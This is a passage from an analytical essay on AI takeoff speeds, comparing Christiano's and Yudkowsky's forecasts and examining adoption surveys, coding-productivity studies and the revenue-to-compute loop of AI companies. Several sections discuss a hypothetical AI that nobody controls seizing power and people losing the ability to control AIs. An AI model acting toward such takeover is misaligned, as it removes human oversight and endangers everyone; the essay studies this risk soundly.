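| 0 | 1 | 101 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 103 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 109 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 27 | 127 | 17% | 21% |
| 4 | 81 | 181 | 43% | 45% |
| 5 | 243 | 343 | 90% | 71% |
| 6 | 729 | 829 | 142% | 88% |

Total output first more than doubles within a year between years 5 and 6. It had already more than tripled between years 1 and 5, so this economy meets the test for a slow takeoff. But growth doesn't reach 6% until year 2, only four years before output more than doubles within a year.

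Someone watching the economy would get even less notice than that. The figures for year 2 come out in year 3, and economists might mistake 6% growth for an ordinary boom. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude pandemic recoveries for a similar reason. If economists waited for another year's figures to be sure, it would be well into year 4, with AI approaching half of all output.

The AI in the table triples every year, as it did before year 0, when it was too small to affect the total. The total appears to explode because it adds a steadily growing quantity to a much larger one that doesn't grow. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the same point with a graph, in which AI barely affects GDP until it is close to transforming everything.

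The example also passes the test only narrowly. Calendar years are an arbitrary choice, and if the periods can start on any day, the first one-year doubling of output begins when AI output reaches 100. Total output grew 1.98-fold over the four years before that, just short of doubling, so the economy fails the test. If human output grows by even half a percent a year, the economy passes again. The next table shows how much the result depends on AI's growth rate.

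| AI output multiplies each year by | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling, human output flat | The same, human output growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.9× | 3.1× |
| 3 | 1.98× | 2.2× |
| 4 | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 5 | 1.3× | 1.5× |

Any value below 2× in the right-hand columns is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. If the human economy grows at its normal rate, an AI sector that triples every year gives a slow takeoff and one that quadruples gives a fast one, though people living through them might not notice much difference.

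Christiano discussed a model like this in a reply to the post. He expects the real economy to be slower than the model for several reasons. People and AI can do more together than the sum of what each does alone, which would raise output earlier. Factories and computers take time to build, and investment can't keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. But AI companies may use much of their AI to make better AI, which would speed things up. When he wrote the essay, he gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance. In the reply he raised this to between 40% and 50%, but put nearly all of that probability on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He put the chance of a powerful AI coming more or less out of nowhere at under 10%.

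Forecasters can use Christiano's test to settle an argument, but it's not much use as an early warning. A government that waited for output to double over four years before acting might have a year or less before the one-year doubling began.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes two common meanings of "takeoff". Capability takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass those of humans. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it. In economic terms, he defines a significant effect as adding about $5 trillion a year to world output, and transformation as something like a tenfold rise in the growth rate.

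AI's capabilities and its economic effects can grow at different rates. AI might become able to do nearly all mental work within a year, while laws, safety worries and a shortage of machines hold back its use for decades. In the extreme case, which Yudkowsky fears, regulation keeps AI out of the economy until an AI that nobody controls seizes power. Economic effects can also grow faster than capabilities, if each generation of AI is easier to adopt than the last. An employer has to rearrange a whole office around a weak AI, but a stronger one might join the video calls like a new colleague.

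The need for physical work and equipment can also make GDP a poor guide to what AI can do. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited mental labour with today's technology and machines would raise output only about fourfold, because physical tasks such as bricklaying would still have to be done. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might then hardly change GDP, though it would matter a great deal to anyone worried about losing control of them.

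Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued most directly against using GDP in this way. He wrote in 2020 that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster. Better AI could lead to both that point and faster growth, but the two may need different abilities and take different lengths of time. Speeding up the world economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than workers in millions of jobs, along with new factories and products. Advising a political faction or a general might take a single very good AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, which would be far too expensive to affect growth.

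He also points to European colonisation. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this, yet world economic growth didn't clearly take off until the 1800s. Christiano replies that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. That acceleration is easier to see now than it would have been in 1700, when nobody was compiling the figures.

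Kokotajlo says it is uncertain whether economic effects will come before or after powerful AI, and this is enough to make GDP a bad signal to wait for. His claim is more modest than Yudkowsky's and harder to answer, since it doesn't require a jump in capability, a secret method or an AI that improves itself overnight.

### AI research before other industries

Recent developments have made it more likely that the economy will react late. In 2021 Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in many industries, including AI research. At some point it would double the speed of AI progress. The speed might double again after another six months, then after three, and so on. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the same process in terms of tools. Early coding assistants help researchers a little, later systems help more, and near-human ones do most of the research, so the last stages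 take much less time than the first.

AI companies have since concentrated on this kind of work. It consists largely of programming, the companies can try a new tool on their own staff the day it works, and they need no regulator's approval. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. That is close to the first step Christiano described, but the estimate covers one company and well-specified tasks, while he was talking about the whole field. Nothing yet shows that the next doubling will take only six months. If his series did hold, though, the next doublings would take 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on, which adds up to a year. It takes longer than that to publish and revise a year's GDP figures.

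GDP is a particularly poor measure of research that a company does for itself. Statisticians generally value such work at what it cost, because nobody buys it. If AI lets 1,000 researchers do the work of 10,000, and salaries and computing bills stay the same, measured output hardly changes. The better models that result add to GDP only when they lead to something the company sells.

A company's revenue growth could even slow just as its AI capabilities were growing faster. This might happen if its internal AI became very good at research and the company moved scarce chips away from customers. Keeping the strongest models in-house, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing in late 2026, would have a similar effect.

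Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. By the same reasoning, if companies hold back AI that could already do a lot of work, its effects on the rest of the economy may arrive all at once when they stop.

Research on this scale needs enormous amounts of hardware, and outsiders can see some of it. Christiano predicted that chip production would expand massively and that AI companies would bid up the prices of what they need. Orders for chips and power should therefore give earlier notice than GDP, although they reflect how much companies expect from AI rather than what it can do.

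### The record to late 2026

Christiano can fairly claim that AI became big business before it became overwhelmingly powerful. In 2021 he expected AI revenue and investment to grow rapidly and eventually reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because regulation would leave too little room for profit. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion, and large technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. These sums aren't in the trillions yet, but they are much closer to Christiano's prediction than to Yudkowsky's.

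Coding tools also improved gradually, as he had predicted, but he badly underestimated how much people would pay for them. He suggested that annual revenue from Codex, then a new programming model from OpenAI, might quickly reach somewhat under $10 million and then double every year. Five doublings from $10 million would give $320 million. If only 1% of the two companies' revenue came from programming, it would be three times that amount. He also wrongly expected competitors to reduce Nvidia's high profit margins.

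Yudkowsky gets little credit for the growth of coding tools because he made no firm prediction about them. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved rapidly in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He did better on a bet about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano about 8%, and it happened in July 2025. If this were the only evidence, anyone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one. But it's weak evidence for sudden jumps, because almost every group of forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and a steeper smooth trend would also explain the result.

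On overall output, neither can claim much so far. AI has had little clear effect on it, apart from the money that companies spend on building data centres, and this is a cost of AI rather than something AI has produced. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary. But Christiano's view doesn't predict anything visible yet either. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is about 0.1% of it, and tripling that would add only 0.2 percentage points to growth. If sales were a good measure of what AI produces, the world would be about two years short of year 0 in the example above. (They may well be a poor one, since customers can gain much more from AI than they pay for it.)

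The speed of that growth is a problem for Christiano's view. He wrote that the main question was how large AI revenue would get before AI transformed the world. He thought a slow takeoff was very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, but unclear if it reached only tens or hundreds of billions. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose almost fivefold in 2025. In the simple model, an AI sector that kept growing that fast until it overtook human output would fail his test. He has reasons to expect growth to slow before then, and the revenue figures don't yet show whether he's right.

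Kokotajlo's argument has held up best. By December 2026, AI models had broken into a hardened test network and found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, while their makers' sales were only about a thousandth of the world economy. Governments would want to hear about such abilities early, and nobody could have learned of them from GDP, though neither event was a point of no return.

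Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that if AI became common enough to produce 10% growth in a year, events would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. He had no similar milestone for his own view. He expects growth to stay ordinary until an AI acts, so ordinary growth can't show that he is wrong.

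## How use spreads, and what adoption figures measure

A model becomes commercially important only when many customers build it into paid work. Economists call the spread of a technology through a population diffusion, and it usually follows an S-curve. Growth is slow at first because few people have seen the technology in use, fastest when about half of its eventual users have it, and slow again when few possible users remain. In the simplest version,

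growth per year = r × A × (1 − A/K)

Here A is the share of people or firms using the technology, K is the share that will eventually use it, and r sets the speed. Solving for A gives

A = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t is time in years and t₀ is the date when use reaches half of K.

Suppose 2% of firms use a tool, 80% eventually will, and the share follows a logistic curve with a growth rate, r, of 1 per year. At the end of each of the next six years, the share is 5%, 13%, 27%, 47%, 63% and 73%. It rises by about 3 points in the first year and about 19 in the fourth, although the tool hasn't changed.

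The equation treats adoption like an infection, in which each user brings in others. A steadily improving tool could produce a similar curve without word of mouth, because firms differ in how reliable a tool must be to be worth its cost.

### From invention to reorganised work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In a 2025 essay, they argued that a new method is only the first stage, and that the pace of later stages depends on how quickly people and institutions change. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay. Language models are the method, and a code editor with built-in AI is a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people change what they do because the technology exists,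 for example by expecting software made for one person.

The essay's main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work, which took about 40 years.

Attempts to turn a model into a useful product can also fail. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a sepsis prediction tool that had done well in the company's own tests. When researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised many false alarms.

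*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that AI still isn't continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity needed wires and new buildings, while AI reaches customers over an internet connection they already have. When a developer improves a model, every existing customer can use the new version the same day. An AI model can also help a company adapt to it, which an electric motor couldn't do, by writing the software that connects it to the company's records, drafting new procedures and answering the staff's questions about them. A better model might therefore shorten the slow stages of adoption too.

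According to *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), coding agents emerged in the first half of 2025 and programmers adopted them very quickly. Workers in other jobs also sometimes use AI without any formal decision by their firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function.

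A worker can paste a letter into a chatbot without the firm changing how it organises work. Among the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of early adoption, though it can't show how long the next stage will take.

### Why adoption figures disagree

The Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 US businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share had reached about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau started asking about AI in "any of its business functions" instead, and the figure rose to about 18%.

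That September, the investment company Apollo had published a chart, based on the old question, that seemed to show large companies giving up AI. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Use among firms with at least 250 employees had been around 12% under the old question. Under the new one, it was about 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by October.

The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The share answering yes hardly moved. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists 24.6% for the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0%. The share of businesses that don't know whether they use it is now 13.9%, compared with 10% or 11% in late 2025, according to International Business Times UK's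 *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

Between those two changes, the Bureau asked the same question for almost a year, and the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. An S-curve drawn through those two points depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. If every firm will eventually use AI, the curve reaches 35% in October 2027 and 71% in October 2030. If only 40% ever will, it reaches 31% and 39% on those dates. With a 40% ceiling, growth should have been fastest when the share was about 20% and then slowed. Instead, the share rose by 2.2 points in the 24 weeks to early May and by 5.1 in the next 22 weeks, which suggests a higher ceiling, better products, or both.

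Firms have been good at predicting their own use. In the Bureau's supplement of November 2025 to January 2026, they expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and actual adoption was between 20.6% and 21.8% from mid-May to late July. AI forecasters have done much worse at predicting benchmark results, but firms have the advantage of knowing their own plans.

Other surveys produce very different adoption figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals and one of senior executives. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds figures from the consultancy McKinsey and the business-spending company Ramp. For Britain, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that use doubled from 16% of businesses to 32% in a year.

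| Figure | What it counts | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | US firms using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| 32% | The same, with each firm weighted by its number of workers | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| 78% | US firms using AI according to their executives, weighted by workers | November 2025 | Allen |
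| 41% | US workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | Allen |
| 12% | US workers who used it daily in the past week | November 2025 | Allen |
| 56% | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | Benaich |
| Nearly 90% | People in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Benaich |
| 32% | UK businesses using AI | January to April 2026 | Ingham |

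Suppose two people at a small accountancy firm use a free chatbot without telling the owner. A survey of workers counts both of them, but the owner tells the Census Bureau that the firm doesn't use AI, and Ramp sees no payment. If another firm pays for a subscription that nobody opens, Ramp counts that firm as an adopter, though an accurate survey wouldn't.

Ramp's sample is also unusual because it consists of Ramp's own customers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarises the result as showing that more than half of all businesses pay for AI. In the same month, fewer than a quarter of firms in the representative Census survey said they had used AI. The blog warns, however, that the payment data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software.

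Large firms explain part of the disagreement. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but have 56% of the workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, adoption would be 0.9% when counted by firm and 56% when weighted by employment. Allen thinks this difference in counting is probably the main reason the executive survey gives 78% and the Census survey 18%. But the Census working paper weighted its results by employment and got only 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points, and most of the rest must come from who answers, what they count as AI use, and which firms take part. Allen notes that executives may now feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

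Government figures can also be old by the time the public sees them. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) came out in October, but interviewers had finished their 3,503 telephone calls in April. More recent worker surveys have produced broadly similar findings. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, cites research in which 43% of US workers and about 36% of UK workers reported using AI for their jobs in early 2026.

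These percentages don't measure how much work AI does. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what someone got done in those hours, their weekly output would rise by only about 4%.

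AI companies can see how people use their products, but each sees only its own customers. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, found that 73% of messages on its consumer plans in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. ChatGPT's total number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much it is used at work.

### From more code to more software

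Programming is the best occupation for studying how AI capability turns into output, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. A programmer usually submits work as a pull request, a proposed change that other people or programs can check before it is added to the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

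To estimate how much of the doubling in output came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they first used the tools, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, so the comparison can't show whether AI caused it. AI therefore raised output to between 1.5 and 2.1 times the old level.

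The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers did not meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Developers who used AI didn't pull further ahead of non-users in output after any of three major model releases, including Claude Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because few non-users were left to compare and a better model might have helped everyone. But it does show that a jump in capability can be hard to detect in a company's output, even with data on every developer.

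The amount of use changed far more than the number of users. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. A survey would have counted someone who used the tool in both months as one user each time, even though the seller's revenue from that person could have risen twentyfold.

Code review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

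The company used AI to relieve a shortage that AI had caused, and did so within months, which gives some support to the idea that AI can help with its own adoption. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands. He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and paid for unlimited use. In code written before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and not statistically significant.

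A pull request is not yet a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had the tools. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

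| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The two studies agree fairly well on pull requests, which both measured. The study by He and colleagues did not cover later stages, so the doubling it found could also have shrunk to a small rise in finished software.

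Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together and approve a release, and extra code can't replace that work. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero they are like left and right shoes, and at infinity either will do. A simple version with equal weights is

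output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code, H is human work on the later steps, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited free code would raise it only to 1.26. But if people also did 20% more of the later work, output would reach 1.47, so a little more reviewing would do almost as much as nearly tripling the code. (The study's full model stacks several such steps.)

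Customer uptake is the last bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. According to MIT Sloan's summary, there was no corresponding increase in downloads or user reviews. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

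These findings leave out a large part of the industry. Quartz (2026) points out that the study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, and that code written today may ship months later. A bank that fixes its payroll system benefits, but the fix won't appear in any app store. The 30% probably understates programmers' total gains, but it's much closer to what the public could notice than a 17-fold rise in lines of code.

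### The productivity J-curve

If adopting a technology mostly means reorganising work, national statistics may miss the early benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson make this argument in *The Productivity J-Curve*, first published as a working paper in 2018. Firms that adopt a major new technology also spend heavily on training, new procedures and experiments. These are investments, like buying a machine, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output, even though they count the hours people spend on them.

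Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign the business around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, even if the new way of working is worth the missing $1 million. The next year the ten return to their usual jobs, the redesign adds $500,000, and sales reach $10.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 17%, although the company is only 5% more productive than when it started. The J-curve is named for this dip followed by a steep rise.

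After adjusting for unmeasured investment connected with computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labour, was about 16% above the official level in 2017.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the average since the Second World War. Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the quarter, which Axios attributed partly to investment in AI. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first covers a full year and the second scales up a single quarter.

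The J-curve could partly explain why productivity growth remained ordinary while AI improved so fast. Reorganisation lowers measured growth only while firms are doing more of it each year. If they spend the same 1% of working hours on it every year, the level of measured productivity is 1% too low but its growth is correct. To turn true growth of 4% into measured growth of 2.1%, firms would have had to move nearly 2% of all working hours into unmeasured reorganisation within a year. In US businesses, that is the work of over two million people. That is possible, but firms that mostly use AI in a few functions for an hour or two a week don't seem to be reorganising on that scale.

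Low use may be enough to explain the figures. The forecasting panel discussed earlier put the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% by the end of 2025. If AI saved a quarter of the time on those tasks, it saved 1.4% of working time, or about half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release. Ordinary changes in productivity growth could easily hide a gain of that size.

Firms' survey answers also suggest small effects so far. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. In a Census supplement that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI hadn't changed their total employment in the past six months, and the rest were about evenly split between increases and decreases.

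### Whether the gains are in large enough industries

The economist Eli Dourado doubts that the statistics are missing anything. In his early 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, he asks what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. Computers, the internet and smartphones transformed his own work, yet US productivity grew slowly for most of that time. He thinks this is because their biggest effects were in the wrong places to raise productivity much.

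He considers the economy industry by industry. In housing, transport and medicine he sees much the same obstacles as Yudkowsky, and he adds energy, where permits and lawsuits delay power lines and solar farms. Clinical trials have also become extremely expensive, and a shortage of ideas has little to do with it. He expects AI to produce a great deal of new media, but media is perhaps 2% of world output, so even doubling its real output would be a one-time gain of only about 2% in the total.

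More generally,

overall growth ≈ sum of (each industry's share of output × its growth)

An industry that makes up 10% of output has to grow ten percentage points faster to add one point to overall growth. If its prices fall as it becomes more productive, its share of output may shrink, and the same improvement will then add less to overall growth.

Dourado remembers trying online video in 1998, getting about one frame a second and deciding it would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he says he would have been right to predict that online video wouldn't contribute much to economic growth.

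In *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter accepts stagnation in the big industries but looks for growth elsewhere. If the semiconductor industry grew by 30% a year, it could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040, or by about 2030 if it grew by 100% a year. This is a good objection to treating today's industry shares as fixed. But customers would have to keep finding uses for all those chips, and the results for new apps show that more supply doesn't guarantee more use.

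Some benefits may also never appear in growth figures. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that AI research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's could matter more to people than any effect on total output. National accounts record only a small part of what a person gains from another twenty healthy years.

Dourado's argument and the J-curve are both consistent with weak productivity figures in 2026, but they lead to different predictions. If the J-curve is right, industries that adopted AI early, such as finance and information, should show large gains once they have finished reorganising, and other industries should follow. Dourado could accept a boom in those early industries, but he would expect housing, energy, transport and health care to hold back the total until governments change the rules. Strong productivity growth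 in software companies over the next few years therefore wouldn't settle the disagreement, but strong growth in construction without any change in planning law would count heavily against him.

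## How sales and investment pay for further development

AI companies can pay for better models before national productivity rises, using money from customers who buy the current models or from investors who expect customers to buy the next ones. A company spends much of this money on computing power, which helps it train a more capable model, and that model can bring in more money. If each new model brings in enough extra money, progress can speed up without any sudden discovery.

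### From capability to money and back

The table divides the loop into five links. The delays are only rough guides.

| Link | Usual delay | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to willingness to pay | Weeks to years | Whether the model is reliable enough for work that customers value |
| Willingness to pay to revenue | Days for a subscription, months for a large contract | How much the seller can charge before customers go elsewhere |
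| Revenue to capital | A few months, or none if investors pay in advance | How fast investors expect sales to grow |
| Capital to computing power | Months for rented capacity, years for a new data centre | When chips, buildings and electricity will arrive, and at what price |
| Computing power to capability | Several months of training and testing | How much better the next model turns out to be |

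A full cycle could take several years if each step waited for the one before. Companies speed this up by ordering data centres for sales they don't have yet. Suppose a company expects its sales to triple every year, and a data centre takes two years to build. It orders enough capacity for nine times its current sales. If sales only double each year, they reach four times the current level, and more than half of the capacity stands idle. The company may then be unable to pay for its buildings, even though its sales grew quickly by most businesses' standards.

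### Money from sales and money from expectations

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's sales almost covered its costs. Its revenue was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Operating costs were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which cost much more than its multi-year deals. It also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

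Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply sales almost fivefold in a year. The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, so first-quarter revenue was a little under $5 billion. Sales therefore rose by about $7 billion in the second quarter and by less, $5.4 billion, in the third. Sales were still well ahead of some aggressive forecasts. Todd notes that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

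OpenAI depends much more on investors than Anthropic does. It told them that its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) puts the operating loss at about $10.9 billion, even though sales to businesses doubled from the quarter before. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of sales, compared with $1.03 for Anthropic. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal's judgment that OpenAI is "far off from profitability".

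OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. This was 25% more than four times its third-quarter sales, probably because the figure was based on a later month, when sales were higher.

Investors have also paid in advance for growth they expect from Anthropic. It raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, beating the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) reports, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic eventually kept a quarter of its sales as profit, and investors valued it as a mature company at 20 times its yearly profit, it would need sales of $300 billion a year to justify the price, more than four times its third-quarter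 rate.

Anthropic's spending plans also assume a lot of growth. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion, roughly a year's revenue at that rate, is due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further payments for computing power.

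Large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google can also fund AI development with profits from their older businesses. When Google builds an AI data centre with money from search advertising, it is still spending in the expectation of future income, because its AI products haven't earned that money. But it can keep spending for longer than a company that has to keep persuading outside investors.

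Expectations can change much faster than sales. On 4 December 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. The company had struggled to increase its sales since September, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026). Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell nearly 8% that day, though AI models were no less capable than the day before. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) also mentions a report that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late, which may have contributed to the fall.

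### A small model of the loop

Suppose a company's revenue rises in proportion to C^a, where C is its computing power. Doubling its computing power then raises revenue by 41% if a is 0.5, by 74% if a is 0.8 and by 100% if a is 1. The company reinvests a fixed share of its revenue every period, and each dollar buys h times as much computing power as it did the period before. So

C(next) = share × compute per dollar × constant × C^a

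If we divide this by the same equation for the previous period, the share and the constant cancel out. Let G be the factor by which computing power grows in a period. Then

G(next) = h × G^a

When a is below 1, growth settles where the two sides balance, at

G = h^(1/(1 − a))

With h = 1.4, computing power eventually grows 1.96-fold per period if a is 0.5, and 5.4-fold if a is 0.8. When a is 1 or more, the growth rate keeps rising. In the next table, each case starts with threefold growth.

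| Period | Growth if a = 0.5 | Growth if a = 0.8 | Growth if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| 2 | 2.4× | 3.4× | 4.2× |
| 3 | 2.2× | 3.7× | 5.9× |
| 4 | 2.1× | 4.0× | 8.2× |
| 5 | 2.0× | 4.2× | 11.5× |
| 6 | 2.0× | 4.4× | 16.1× |
| Eventually | 1.96× | 5.4× | No limit |

After one period, someone watching the company could not tell which column it was in. By the sixth period, computing power grows eight times as much in the last column as in the first.

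The reinvested share has no effect on the eventual growth rate. Compared with leaving the share unchanged, doubling it would eventually give the company four times as much computing power if a is 0.5, or 32 times as much if a is 0.8, but growth would then return to its old rate. Investors can therefore keep growth above that rate only by paying for more and more of the spending. With a at 0.5, the company would have to raise the share by 24% every period to keep growing threefold. If it started by spending all its revenue, after five periods it would be spending $2.90 for every dollar of sales, with investors supplying $1.90 of that.

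It's hard to estimate *a* from companies' sales. If a company doubles its computing power and its revenue rises fivefold, the formula gives *a* = 2.3. But much of the extra revenue may come from customers who were slow to adopt a tool that was already good enough for them, and that growth ends once they have all adopted it.

The model also leaves out better software. When a is 0.5 and improved methods double what each chip can do every period, computing power eventually grows 3.9-fold instead of 1.96-fold. Shortages slow growth. In the model, heavy buying doesn't raise the price of computing power, but Anthropic's expensive short-term deals suggest that it does. If a were 0.8 and high demand reduced h from 1.4 to 1.1, growth would fall from 5.4-fold to 1.6-fold.

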